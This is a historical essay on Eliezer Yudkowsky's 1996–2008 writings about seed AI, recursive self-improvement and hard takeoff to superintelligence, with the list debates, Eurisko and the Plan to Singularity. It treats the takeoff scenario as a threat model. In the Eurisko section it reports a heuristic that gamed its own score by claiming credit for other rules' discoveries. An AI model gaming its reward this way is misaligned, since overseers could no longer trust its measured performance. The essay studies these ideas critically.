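# Seed AI and the Forecast of Superintelligence within Hours to Weeks, 1996–2008

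## Seed AI: the idea, the author and the texts

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that can understand and modify its own code and use each gain in intelligence to find further gains. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term in the late 1990s. In essays, technical papers and blog posts from 1996 to 2008, he argued that an AI could go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's in nearly every intellectual task. His estimates of how long this would take vary widely between texts. The general idea is older than his work. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of a machine that builds a smarter machine, which then builds an even smarter one. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *What is the Singularity?* (1993) that the creation of superhuman AI would end the human era.

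### A program that works on its own code

Most programs begin as source code, which people write as text and another program, the compiler, turns into instructions for the machine. Because source code is stored in ordinary files, a program can open its own, change some lines, compile the result and start the new version in place of the old one. These steps are easy, but choosing the changes is hard because most random edits to working code break it.

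*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives a real example, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko consisted almost entirely of heuristics, or executable rules of thumb, and some of these rules altered other rules, including the ones that did the altering. One alteration turned "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". Many others produced rules that crashed, and Eurisko discarded them. Yudkowsky called Eurisko in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, though it had no general intelligence and varied its rules much as mutation varies genes.

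A seed AI would choose its changes the way a programmer does. Yudkowsky (1999) gives a clear short definition in *Re: AI*, a mailing-list reply in which he also claimed the term as his own. He wrote that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, the general design of the mind. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again. It continues until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology, the construction of machines at the scale of molecules. He added that the process requires self-awareness, but only in the sense that the program has a model of itself, not that it has conscious experience.

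An AI that programs as well as the team that wrote it should be able to improve itself. The team's skill was enough to bring the AI to its present level, so the AI should be able to find at least some of the improvements that the team would have found next. Once it makes them, the new version is a slightly better programmer than the team and can notice improvements that the earlier version missed. This process, in which a change to the system also improves its ability to make the next change, is called recursive self-improvement.

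Much self-improvement is not recursive in this sense. Programmers can run an optimising compiler on its own source code to produce a faster compiler, but the new compiler applies the same optimisations as the old one, so a second pass gains little or nothing. The argument for a seed AI requires that improvements make the AI better at finding further improvements. It also requires that this ability grow at least as fast as further improvements become harder to find, and nothing in the argument so far guarantees that.

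Later usage has narrowed the term a little. The definition on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, requires that the program rewrite its code "without human intervention". Yudkowsky's own short definitions do not include that condition.

### Hard and soft takeoff

A takeoff is the passage from about human-level AI to superintelligence. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, and a hard takeoff takes a very short time. Estimates of how short vary even within *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky gave "days or hours" in the glossary, but "weeks or hours to superintelligence" in a table of planning assumptions near the front, where he contrasted it with a "slow takeoff" of "months or years to transhumanity".

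The start and end points of a takeoff also vary. In the glossary, a takeoff may start while the AI is still below human level ("prehuman or human-equivalent"). In the table, the slow takeoff ends at transhumanity, which is any ability above the human level, while the hard takeoff ends at superintelligence, which is far beyond that. Yudkowsky also conceded that human-equivalence was an "ambiguous and arguable" notion. Anyone comparing his durations therefore has to check what each one measures.

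### The author and the Institute

Yudkowsky was born on 11 September 1979, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, so he was seventeen when he wrote the first of these texts in November 1996. He held no academic post. Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes him as mostly self-educated and involved with the Extropians, a group that wanted to use technology to extend human life and ability. Much of his early writing on AI first appeared on mailing lists like theirs.

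Yudkowsky (1999) made the case for an institute in *The Plan to Singularity*. By "Singularity" he meant the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He believed that nanotechnology would sooner or later produce weapons that could destroy humanity, and that a transhuman AI could prevent this if it came first. He therefore set a target date of 2010 for the whole project, and preferably 2005, but called these dates deadlines, not forecasts. The institute would be a nonprofit that paid people to work full time, raised money to run the final program on rented supercomputers, and accepted tax-deductible donations from sympathisers. He expected it to begin with one or two full-time developers.

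Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, with the Atkinses' money. According to Timelines, its stated purpose in the following years was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which meant a seed AI that would benefit people and not harm them. From 2005 the Institute turned its attention to the dangers of superintelligent AI, and in January 2013 it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

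### The texts in the order of writing

- November 1996: "Staring into the Singularity", an essay on what happens to the growth of computing speed once AIs do the research. The copy in circulation is a revision, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001).
- September 1998: "Coding a Transhuman AI", on how to design a seed AI. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, announced it to a mailing list as "about halfway complete" and offered several alternative titles, among them "The Art of Seed AIs", so the term is at least that old. A new version followed in May 2000, which Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, introduced with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."
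- 1999 to 2000: *The Plan to Singularity*, on the technology, money and people that the project would need. Yudkowsky told one mailing list about it in September 1999 and published version 1.0 on 1 January 2000.
- 2001: "General Intelligence and Seed AI", the theory of mind behind the project, and in June *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to keep such a mind benevolent.
- 2002: Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, analysed the mind as a system of many interdependent parts. He announced a draft in April 2002. The printed version (2007) fills more than a hundred pages of *Artificial General Intelligence*, a volume that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited.
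- 2005: "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited and which came out in 2008.
- November and December 2008: blog posts in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast and how locally an AI might improve. MIRI published them in 2013 as a book by Hanson and Yudkowsky.

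The dates of writing are a better guide than the dates of publication to what Yudkowsky believed and when. He drafted the *Levels* chapter six years before the blog debate with Hanson and wrote the Global Risk chapter about halfway between them, but all three were published within two years and can look like statements of a single position. Yudkowsky rejected the search for a single essence of intelligence in the *Levels* draft in 2002, when the Institute was not yet two years old, although the chapter was not printed until 2007, just before the debate.

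Revision causes a similar but smaller problem. The surviving copy of *The Plan to Singularity* includes a note, written after July 2000, in which Yudkowsky declared much of the document obsolete, and he last modified the file in April 2001. Sentences in the 2001 copy of "Staring into the Singularity" may have been added after 1996.

Yudkowsky later wrote on his personal website that he considered "everything dated 2002 or earlier" to be "completely obsolete". Taken literally, this covers every text in the list through *Levels* and leaves only the Global Risk chapter and the blog posts. On the same page, he wrote that he no longer thought the theory in *Levels* was useful for building an AI from scratch, but he still rated it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. He wrote this when he expected the book containing *Levels* to appear in late 2006, so he had given up the theory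 as a guide to building an AI before it was published.

His disavowal is one sentence long and gives no reasons, so it does not make clear how much he was disowning. But the same page contains a new account of the intelligence explosion, in which a sufficiently smart AI rewrites itself in a positive feedback cycle "that would shoot upward and arrive at superintelligence". So he kept the central idea. He seems to have dropped the particular designs and arguments he had used to support it, and those are what a historian has to examine.

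### Three claims inside the forecast

The forecast of a hard takeoff combines three claims that need separate evidence: the improvement loop exists, it runs fast, and people need to do little design work to start it.

In the loop, an AI's gains help it to make further gains, but the total may still be small. If each round of improvement yields half as much as the round before, the program can go on improving for ever and never gain more in total than twice what it gained in the first round. If each round instead makes the program ten per cent more capable, its ability grows without limit until the hardware runs out. Yudkowsky knew that self-improvement could fade. In *Creating Friendly AI* he proposed an alarm that would go off when a program's self-improvements suddenly multiplied, and remarked that such a burst "may also peter out almost immediately". Much later, in *Intelligence Explosion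 Microeconomics*, he named the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a mind gets back from the intelligence it spends on improving itself. In September 1998 Yudkowsky (1998) had already said, in *Re: Singularity*, that a passage in his 1996 essay was meant to illustrate positive feedback and was not a technical argument for it.

Speed also depends on how long each round lasts. If the loop adds ten per cent each time, twenty-five rounds make the program almost eleven times as capable. If a round lasts an hour, because the AI only has to think and recompile, this takes about a day. If a round lasts a month, because the AI must run long tests or wait for new machines, it takes about two years. Only the first case is a hard takeoff, although the loop is the same in both. Limits on computation affect both this point and the first, and Yampolskiy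 (2015) made them a main subject of his survey of self-improving programs, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

The amount of design work a seed AI needs determines who could build one and when, and Yudkowsky changed his mind about that amount within a year. In *The Plan to Singularity* he wrote that a seed AI would take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design", far more than a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, and that a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget. He therefore proposed creating an entire AI industry first. After the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", he wrote in a note added to the *Plan* that a private research team might manage it with fewer resources than he had thought, and that the industry might be unnecessary.

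Yudkowsky changed his view of what it would take to build the seed, but not his forecast of a fast takeoff, which had never depended on the seed being simple. In June 2001 he called an "ultrarapid takeoff" the most likely scenario. Less than a year later, in *Levels*, he wrote that even a primitive general intelligence might "require a tremendous amount of functional complexity".

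## The 1996 essay: computing speed that doubles ever faster

Yudkowsky posted the argument of "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians' mailing list two days before the essay appeared. He had claimed there that superhuman minds would keep creating smarter ones without limit. Hanson replied that nobody knew this, because getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter minds would take longer over each step. On 16 November 1996 Yudkowsky answered that computer power doubles every two years, that it doubles every two *subjective* years, and that it therefore "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". He called this "recursive Moore's Law", after the observation by a founder of the chip maker Intel that the computing power available at a given price doubles at regular intervals.

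The argument depends on the word "subjective". A subjective year is the amount of thinking a person does in a calendar year, so a mind that runs twice as fast as a human brain does two subjective years of thinking in one calendar year. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already worked out a similar acceleration in 1985.

### Two years, one year, six months

In the essay, as quoted at length by Hanson (1998) in *Singularity*, Yudkowsky's premise was that computers get faster because researchers and technicians find ways to make them faster, and that these people's minds have stayed the same throughout. A doubling every two years is therefore the pace set by people who do not themselves think any faster.

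If AIs take over the research when they think exactly as fast as people, their first doubling needs two years of work and takes two calendar years. They then run at twice the speed, so the next two years of work take one calendar year. The third doubling takes six months and the fourth three months. The total time is S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years. Halving every term gives the same series without its first term, so S/2 = S − 2 and S is four years. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the speed has a singularity, in the mathematical sense, at the end of it.

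| Doubling | Speed at its start (human = 1) | Time it takes | Time left in the series at its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 4th | 8 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 8th | 128 | 5.7 days | 11.4 days |
| 16th | 32,768 | 32 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 20th | 524,288 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |

In the first two years speed doubles once, as it would have done under human researchers. After three years the AIs think four times as fast as people. The eighth doubling is the first to take less than a week, and it starts only eleven days before the four years end, when the AIs already think more than a hundred times as fast as people. The sixteenth is the first to take less than an hour.

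The total time is always twice the length of the first doubling, so going from human speed to the limit in two weeks would require a first doubling of one week. That could happen if the AIs began the work about a hundred times faster than human researchers, but then the series would no longer start at human equivalence.

A finite limit on speed hardly changes these durations. Porter (1997), in *COMP/MISC*, calculated the time for machines that can become at most a million times faster than a brain, a guess he took from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. A millionfold gain is about twenty doublings, or forty subjective years. Porter started his sum at the one-year step and got about a minute less than two calendar years. Including the initial two-year step gives two minutes less than four years.

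### What Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, and the date 2021

People usually quote the essay from Yudkowsky's revision of 27 May 2001. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied the opening lines from his site into her blog. They give doubling times of two years, one year, six months, three months and 1.5 months, followed by the word "Singularity". Yudkowsky then invites the reader to plug in current computing speeds, the doubling time and the raw processing power of the brain, and "the numbers match in: 2021". That is the year computers would match the brain's speed, so the series would start in 2021 and end four years later.

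In 1996 Yudkowsky gave the date as 2025. Ten days after announcing the essay, in *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote to someone *Fortune* had interviewed on that subject and included a "Quick Intro To The Singularity". He now used a doubling time of eighteen months, which Michael Lorrey had given on the list as the correct statement of Moore's law, and this shortened the four years to three. He put the brain at 10^17 operations per second and current computers at 10^12. Closing this 100,000-fold gap takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or about twenty-five years, a period that runs from late 1996 to late 2021. Adding the three years gives his "approximately 2025". The later text's date of 2021 therefore fits the 1996 inputs, though in that text it marks a different event.

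The essay's date for human equivalence changed between versions. In the copy that Hanson quoted in September 1998, computers reach it "at around 2035". A change in the doubling time alone could explain most of the shift, because at two years per doubling the 100,000-fold gap would not close until about 2030.

### The objections of November 1996

Hanson wrote on 17 November, "Computer power does not equal smartness." A faster computer running the same program gives the same answers sooner. William Kitchen, another member of the list, replied the same day that the scenario starts with computers already about as intelligent as people, and that speed alone would be enough from there. This is a fair answer for any research that people could finish given enough time, but not if some later doubling needs an idea that a mind of human quality would not reach at any speed.

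Eugene Leitl questioned whether raw speed turns into useful speed. He wrote that the rate at which processors can fetch data from memory was hardly rising, and that software used up whatever the hardware gained. As an example, he said that his home machine two generations earlier had started in about a second, ready for programming. He estimated that a workstation of the time was equivalent to a hundred biological neurons.

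Hanson's other objection was that Yudkowsky needed "a bit more detailed argument" for a doubling every two subjective years. The history of computing cannot provide that argument by itself. Human researchers have always thought at the same speed, so a doubling every two calendar years and a doubling every two years of thought would have left identical records. The number of researchers, however, has changed. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that doubling times had not improved in proportion to the number of people working on hardware, and he did not expect doubling that number to have a proportional effect the next year. If more and more people were needed to keep up the same pace, each doubling took more thought than the one before. This evidence points against Yudkowsky's premise, but it is not conclusive, because two engineers may duplicate each other's work in a way that one engineer at double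 speed would not.

If each doubling of computer speed requires 50 per cent more thought than the last, each step takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the total time rises from four years to eight. If the thought required rises by 90 per cent each time, the total is forty years. If it doubles each time, every doubling takes two years indefinitely, and the AIs merely continue Moore's law. Before Yudkowsky posted his four-year argument, Hanson had raised the possibility that the difficulty might grow as fast as the ability. Yudkowsky had written that recursive Moore's law would outrun any task "no matter *how* it scales up", but his four-year total holds only if every doubling requires the same amount of thought.

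A new generation of chips also requires building the factory, making the chips and testing them, and faster thinking does not shorten these steps in proportion. If even one month of this work per generation cannot be removed, speed can double at most once a month. The millionfold gain then takes twenty months longer, and the doublings that last days or minutes never happen.

Kitchen and the programmer Hal Finney disputed the contrast between past and future on which the argument rests. Designers in 1996 already used computers to lay out, simulate and check circuits, so computers were already helping to produce faster computers. Finney thought this feedback caused the exponential growth. Kitchen expected that intelligent machines would perhaps shorten the doubling time but leave it constant. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky in effect answered that giving Intel's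 engineers much older or much newer computers would change the doubling time by about a month. If so, the existing feedback is weak, and the steady growth of the past shows neither what strong feedback would do nor that the feedback would become strong.

Leitl mainly argued that computing was already in the "saturation zone". He expected a jump when machines with very many processors became common, then a halt at the limits of printing circuits with light, and then a wait for nanotechnology. Growth in jumps separated by waits does not produce regular halvings. But in September 1996, in a passage that Hanson (1996) quoted in *What is Intelligence?*, Leitl had described a feedback loop that would raise both the number of artificial minds and their intelligence "on a week-to-month scale". A forecast in weeks thus appeared on the list before Yudkowsky's forecast of four years, and it relied on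 more and better minds as well as faster hardware.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Almost at once, in the letter of 28 November, Yudkowsky called the arguments in his quick introduction "totally implausible". He thought them too optimistic because bacteria in a dish also double at a steady rate but do not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria cannot think. He conceded that doubling stops when resources run out, but claimed that intelligent growth would find ways round the shortage.

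When Finney raised the existing feedback two days later, Yudkowsky replied that he had covered all that on his web page and wanted help with a form letter, not a discussion. He answered a similar complaint in capitals, saying that this was not philosophy but "memetic engineering", the design of ideas that spread. He was also dismissive of physical limits, writing "Theoretical maximum? Whose theory?" in an October 1997 discussion of how much computing a piece of matter can do.

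Yudkowsky gave his fullest reply in September 1998, after Hanson had reopened the question. He agreed that nothing justified continuing the eighteen-month doubling for ever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities and doubling time of human researchers. But he defended the scenario as a "least-case argument", since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in the quality of thought, and the real process should therefore be faster. Hanson answered that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other respects, and that Yudkowsky had to meet those criticisms before anyone could treat it as a lower bound. Hanson was right about the logic, because the scenario also left out rising costs and slow factories and so could err in either direction. Yudkowsky's qualitative point still holds, that past rates of progress are a poor guide once technology can improve the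 minds that produce it, but it doesn't show how long the process would take.

Hanson asked for a technical analysis of the timing, and Yudkowsky declined. He wrote that he could fake a graph of power, intelligence and speed, but that it would be "a statistical lie", and that he had enough confidence in his "rough models". In the same exchange he nonetheless estimated that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after the creation of an AI with transhuman scientific and technological abilities. This is much shorter than four years, but it is counted from a higher level than human equivalence. He based the estimate on his "amateur's grasp of fast infrastructures", for which he relied on Drexler, and did not use the doubling series.

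By then Yudkowsky already had another model, on a web page to which he referred Hanson. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky 1998) related a program's intelligence to its efficiency and computing power, and allowed that the process might stall for years at about the human level. By 2012 the Institute no longer relied on the 1996 premises. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) did not assume that Moore's law would continue or that faster computers meant faster thought.

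### Smartness, and why nobody could predict what came next

The four-year series was secondary to the essay's main purpose. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced the essay as an attempt to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and the futility of discussing life after the Singularity. This required an account of smartness that went beyond speed, and he quoted that account to the list in December 1996.

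On this account, smartness is the measure of what a mind finds obvious, finds obvious in retrospect, can comprehend and can invent. Each depends on the mind's "semantic primitives", the units of meaning it grasps in one step, and on the structures it can build from them. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found. Yudkowsky compared this gap between comprehending and inventing to the distinction in the theory of computation between problems a computer can solve quickly (P) and problems for which it can quickly check a proposed solution (NP).

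A being could become smarter by perceiving structures as single units when it once had to assemble them, as a practised reader sees a word where a child spells out letters. Yudkowsky called a complete change of this kind a Perceptual Transcend. Everything the being could previously have understood would then be obvious in retrospect, and everything it could have invented would be obvious. A mind one such step above us would take in all of human knowledge as we take in a picture.

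This is why Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to predict what such a mind would do. A person would have to think with its primitives, which human brains cannot hold. In principle a person could simulate the mind step by step, since any general computer can imitate any other, but he estimated that this would take billions of years of work.

Computing speed that doubles ever faster would produce incomprehensible minds only if the computing power could be turned into new primitives. Finney had noted that if human-like minds simply run faster, they progress no faster by their own clock, and he saw no qualitative change for those who take part. Yudkowsky thought new primitives would be "fairly easy to engineer" with enough computing power, but he left open whether a new kind of thought would emerge, and he admitted to having invented the Perceptual Transcend in "maybe thirty seconds". A member signing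 as Twirlip doubted that anyone could extrapolate from differences among human minds to minds beyond them. Another objected that intelligence was a cluster of distinct skills and that Yudkowsky's "measure" measured nothing. Yudkowsky accepted that people differ in which primitives they handle well, and proposed the SAT, the American college entrance test, as a measure of the ability to trace single causal links, adding "I don't know why".

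A mind that nobody can follow may still be predictable in some respects. Finney (1998) pointed out that ants can predict some of what people do. Yudkowsky made such a prediction in the message that contained his definitions, writing that "the Powers" (the superintelligences) "will be ethical and they won't knock us off". He reasoned that a mind that questions all its goals will look for a goal that justifies itself, and that if human life has objective meaning, the Powers will know it.

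## Designing a program that rewrites itself, 1998–2000

In the 1996 argument, an AI improves only by getting faster chips, so it has to wait for them to be manufactured. By September 1998, Yudkowsky was describing an AI that improves by rewriting its own program. He was responding to an objection from Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, during an online colloquium on Vinge's idea of the Singularity. More was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would immediately become drastically superintelligent. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He began listing the properties of a self-improving program that bore on the answer, decided that the list deserved its own page, and started "Coding a Transhuman AI".

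### Better code on the same machine

In *Singularity Analysis*, his reply to More, Yudkowsky described a seed AI by three quantities. Power is the program's raw computing capacity. Intelligence here is mainly its ability to write code. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power. Power stays fixed in the short run because new hardware takes months to arrive. Efficiency can rise in that time, because a more intelligent program can write tighter code for itself, which leaves more computing free for thought.

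If each gain in intelligence lets an AI improve its efficiency enough to produce another gain at least as large, the process sustains itself. Yudkowsky called the level at which this starts the "Transcend Point". If each gain is much smaller than the last, the gains dwindle and the AI "bottlenecks".

The objection about factories doesn't apply to this version, because a program can rewrite and recompile itself as fast as it can think. But nobody had data on a program improving itself on fixed hardware, whereas Moore's law had decades of data behind it. How far such a program could get depends on how inefficient its first version is. Yudkowsky considered two cases. In the first, a crude seed AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Once it becomes as efficient as the brain, it can do the same thinking on 1 per cent of the machine and use the rest for further intelligence.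 In the second, human programmers are better at designing intelligence than evolution was, and the AI reaches human ability on a tenth of the brain's computing power. It may then have no waste left to remove, and could stay at the human level through two or three doublings of hardware. He put the upper limit for such a stall at ten years.

He expected a bottleneck at the architecture, followed by a "sharp snap upwards" that would start below the human level and pass it quickly. A program that does not understand its own overall design can only speed up the parts it already has, whereas one that does can add new abilities or write a better AI. He admitted that evolution seemed to support More's view, since all humans think at roughly the same level and a growing mind might well stop there too. But he argued that brains do not redesign themselves. Genes fix the architecture and a much simpler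 process wires up the neurons, so where evolution stopped is no guide to where a self-designing mind would stop. This argument removes one reason to expect a stall at the human level without giving any reason to expect a snap.

Hanson asked Yudkowsky what he based his conclusions on, if not on other processes in which intelligence grows. Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He also appealed to the history of AI, which he saw as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures", and counted neural networks, David Marr's work on vision and Eurisko among the wins. Hanson also asked why an isolated seed AI should find a very long stream of such easy wins. The history does not explain why it would, because human researchers made those breakthroughs, with long gaps between them.

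### Domain modules and the codic cortex

The mind in "Coding a Transhuman AI" consists of domain modules, which Yudkowsky shortened to "domdules". Each module gives the AI four abilities in some field, such as chess. The AI can represent the field, using data structures that mirror the board and the pieces. It can notice simple facts, using small pieces of code called codelets that attach notes such as "this rook attacks that pawn". It can understand those facts by connecting them to goals, so that it sees the attack as part of a plan. It can also invent, starting from a goal and creating a design that meets it.

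Matt Gingell, a reader of the document, thought the design repeated classical AI, with a store of knowledge for each subject and a central model of the world. In September 1999 Yudkowsky replied that the modules held codelets, not knowledge. The domains he had in mind were causality and similarity, not subjects like cars or the French Revolution. He described the world-model as the sum of what the modules contained.

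The important module for self-improvement is the one for source code. Yudkowsky called it a "codic cortex", after the visual cortex, the part of the brain that turns signals from the eyes into edges, surfaces and objects. People have no such organ for programs, so they read code line by line and work out what it does by reasoning. *The Plan to Singularity* compared a human programmer to a blind painter, who has to draw a picture pixel by pixel without seeing it. The AI would have the missing sense from the start. In June 1999 a reader asked what sort of simulated world the AI would live in. Yudkowsky answered that it needed none, because it was already native to code, the richest domain people had ever found.

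Finney said he had never understood the idea. He compared the codic cortex to the "watchmakers" in a novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, animals that improve any machine by instinct. They make a coffee maker produce better coffee although they have never drunk any. Finney argued that nobody can improve a device without knowing what it is for, so a module without that knowledge could make only small local improvements, as compilers already did.

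Four days later, in *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), Yudkowsky replied that a codic cortex sees code rather than writing it. In one of his examples, a line of code follows a pointer, a variable that holds the address of some data, without first checking that it leads anywhere. The codic cortex would register the missing check as the eye registers an edge. It might do this by simulating each line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, to get an image of what the line does. Higher layers form concepts from these perceptions, such as that the whole program plays tic-tac-toe, and he wrote that the codic cortex is helpless without them.

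This largely concedes Finney's point. The difficulty moves to the layer that forms concepts, and nobody had built one that could do what Yudkowsky needed. He also remarked that Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, has no chess cortex and plays by using concepts he has formed about what he sees. Evidently an expert can do very well with concepts and no special sense. A later piece from the Foresight Institute, *Singularity and the codic cortex*, begins with a programmer who wrote thousands of working lines a day until he learned about DO-loops, the instructions that make a computer repeat a step, and this one idea was worth more to him than his fluency in writing code.

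Yudkowsky's case for the module rested on combining it with humanlike thought. In *Singularity Analysis* he imagined a Kasparov who could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, go blank for a fraction of a second while a search program ran through a million moves, and come back with the answer. He thought an AI with human concepts and a machine's speed at routine work would have the same advantage in programming, so "human-equivalent" AI would in practice already be well beyond human.

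### Eurisko

The only program Yudkowsky could point to was Lenat's Eurisko, which the *Plan* called the best existing example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI". Lenat had earlier written AM, which explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics. AM's discoveries dried up after a while, and Lenat concluded that the heuristics had to change as the program moved into new areas. He therefore stored each heuristic in Eurisko in the same form as the concepts it worked on, with separate entries for when it applied, what it did and how much it was worth, so that one heuristic could alter another.

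This also let a rule improve its score without improving anything else. Lenat found that one new heuristic had quickly reached almost the highest possible worth by listing itself as a co-discoverer of other heuristics' valuable results.

Eurisko's best-known success came in a contest based on the science-fiction game Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of warships and then fights the other fleets. Lenat gave the program the rules and had it simulate battles between its own designs. It settled on a large number of small, slow, heavily armoured ships, a design human players thought absurd. Lenat won the American national tournament with this fleet in 1981, although Eurisko had never fought a human player. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a new design. Eurisko also proposed three-dimensional circuits for computer chips, with components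 on top of one another. Yudkowsky's test for a promising AI was whether it did at least one thing no human had done, and he thought Eurisko passed it in both fields.

It is hard to say how much of this was the program's own work. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the Traveller victory and Eurisko 40 per cent. He had also chosen the subjects and written the vocabulary in which the program described them. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a LessWrong contributor asked whether Eurisko might have been a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. Lenat had not released the source code, so outsiders could not test this by running the program, and the contributor proposed to rebuild it. In 2013 another contributor took up the narrower question of replicating the Traveller win with publicly known techniques. If ordinary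 search can find a winning fleet, the victory shows that Eurisko searched a rule book well, but it is weak evidence that rewriting its own heuristics helped it win.

Eurisko did not keep improving, which Yudkowsky attributed in 1998 to its inability to program new domains. Someone had to write the vocabulary for Traveller before the program could have any rules about Traveller, and once Eurisko had tried the useful variations on what it had been given, it had nothing new to vary. Yudkowsky expected seed AIs in general to meet this bottleneck at the architecture. Lenat thought instead that the program lacked knowledge, and in the 1980s he turned to Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. A critic told Yudkowsky in 1998 that he cited Eurisko as a big win but ignored the lesson its author had drawn from it. The disagreement affects the forecast, because an AI held back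 only by its architecture could break through by understanding its own design and then go on improving by itself, whereas one that lacked knowledge would need a long period of learning in each new field, however well it could rewrite its code.

### From a programming language to a compiler that improves itself

The *Plan* has fourteen technological stages. Yudkowsky worked them out backwards from the seed AI, asking what would have to exist before it. He recorded realizing, before dawn on 28 April 1999, that the path could start with a programming language.

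The language, Flare, would keep a program's code, data and current state in XML, a text format in which any item can carry labels. A programmer or an AI could then annotate any part of a program with its purpose. Flare did not exist yet, and Yudkowsky apologised for describing it in the present tense. People would write the first version, Flare Zero, which would not modify itself. He hoped they could release it within six months to a year and make it stable enough for AI work within one to two years, but he called all these times "wild guesses".

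Aicore One, or "Chrystalyn", would be a framework of general modules for goals, causes and similarity, to which programmers could add modules for their own subjects. It was meant to improve its own heuristics at least as reflexively as Eurisko had, but it could not change its architecture or learn a new subject by itself. People would write and connect the modules by hand. Yudkowsky estimated six months to a year for the basic design, two to three years before the program did something impressive, and another year before businesses could use it.

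The next six stages would gradually combine the AI with the language. Flare One would have an AI helping to find bugs, and could spread work over several processors. Flare Two, at least a year later, would build the AI into the language itself, so that it could often tell when a programmer was misusing a piece of software. Aicore Two would add a worldwide pool through which AIs exchanged heuristics. The program could now change its rules on a large scale, but Yudkowsky thought the pool would be no more intelligent than its cleverest member. He worried that it would make all the easy gains in the first two days and then find nothing more. Scalable software, the eighth stage, would work better, not just faster, on better hardware. He proposed it partly for economic reasons, because he feared that people would stop buying faster computers and that the chip industry would then stop making them.

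The self-optimizing compiler (2.2.9) would arrive after Flare and Aicore had "been around for a few years". By then volunteers would have written enough modules for the AI to translate any programming language into Flare, Flare into machine code, and machine code back into readable code. The AI could therefore examine itself in the computer's memory and optimise every part, but its architecture would stay the same. Yudkowsky called this a "long, slow, extended step".

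### From the compiler to "Transcendence"

In the tenth stage, adaptive hardware utilization, the program would adapt its code to whatever processors it ran on, including chips with thousands of small processors that nobody yet knew how to program. The plan did not depend on this stage, because chip makers would still have to build those chips at their industry's pace. Yudkowsky gave no duration for this stage or the next three.

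With Aicore Three (2.2.11) the program would begin to change its architecture. The modules would learn how to connect to one another, and the AI could replace parts of its code with its own versions. People would still label the functions and document the code for it. He thought there was some chance of a Singularity at this point, enough that he wanted a safe goal system in place beforehand. But he expected the AI to be good at coding tricks and unable to do scientific research, because it would still lack what he called a "fundamental spark of creativity, of smartness".

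Ubiquitous AI (2.2.12) would let people use ordinary language to tell computers what they wanted. This stage would add nothing essential to the program's ability to rewrite itself, and Yudkowsky thought the project could do without it. He was not sure it was a good idea, because he feared it would cause mass unemployment and worse.

Elisson (2.2.13) is the seed AI of "Coding a Transhuman AI". It would be able to change everything about itself, from its low-level code to its architecture and the reasoning behind that architecture. This stage would require more human work than any other. Researchers would have to explain all of this to the program in a form it could use, give it "better thinking" as a measurable goal, and copy every useful feature of human thought that science had identified. After that, Yudkowsky wrote, it would be "only a short step up to self-invention", because in theory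 a program can find any design by searching through all of them, and a mind that understands search can do so in practice. This is the weakest step in the *Plan*. The number of possible programs multiplies with every added line, so an AI that relied on searching them would never finish. It would need a way to tell which few designs are worth trying, and understanding search does not provide one.

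In the last stage, Transcendence (2.2.14), one version of Elisson rewrites itself much more creatively than before and reaches the limits of its computer. If the Institute's own machines are not enough, people rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars. The AI then redesigns itself repeatedly. Yudkowsky expected a "fast transition" from well below human intelligence to well above it, but he did not say how long it would take. He argued that Cro-Magnons program better than Neanderthals, so a small increase in intelligence near the human level should sharply improve programming ability. Since Neanderthals never programmed, this comparison is an assumption. If he was wrong and the AI stopped at the human level, the Institute would have to announce it to the public and hope for the best.

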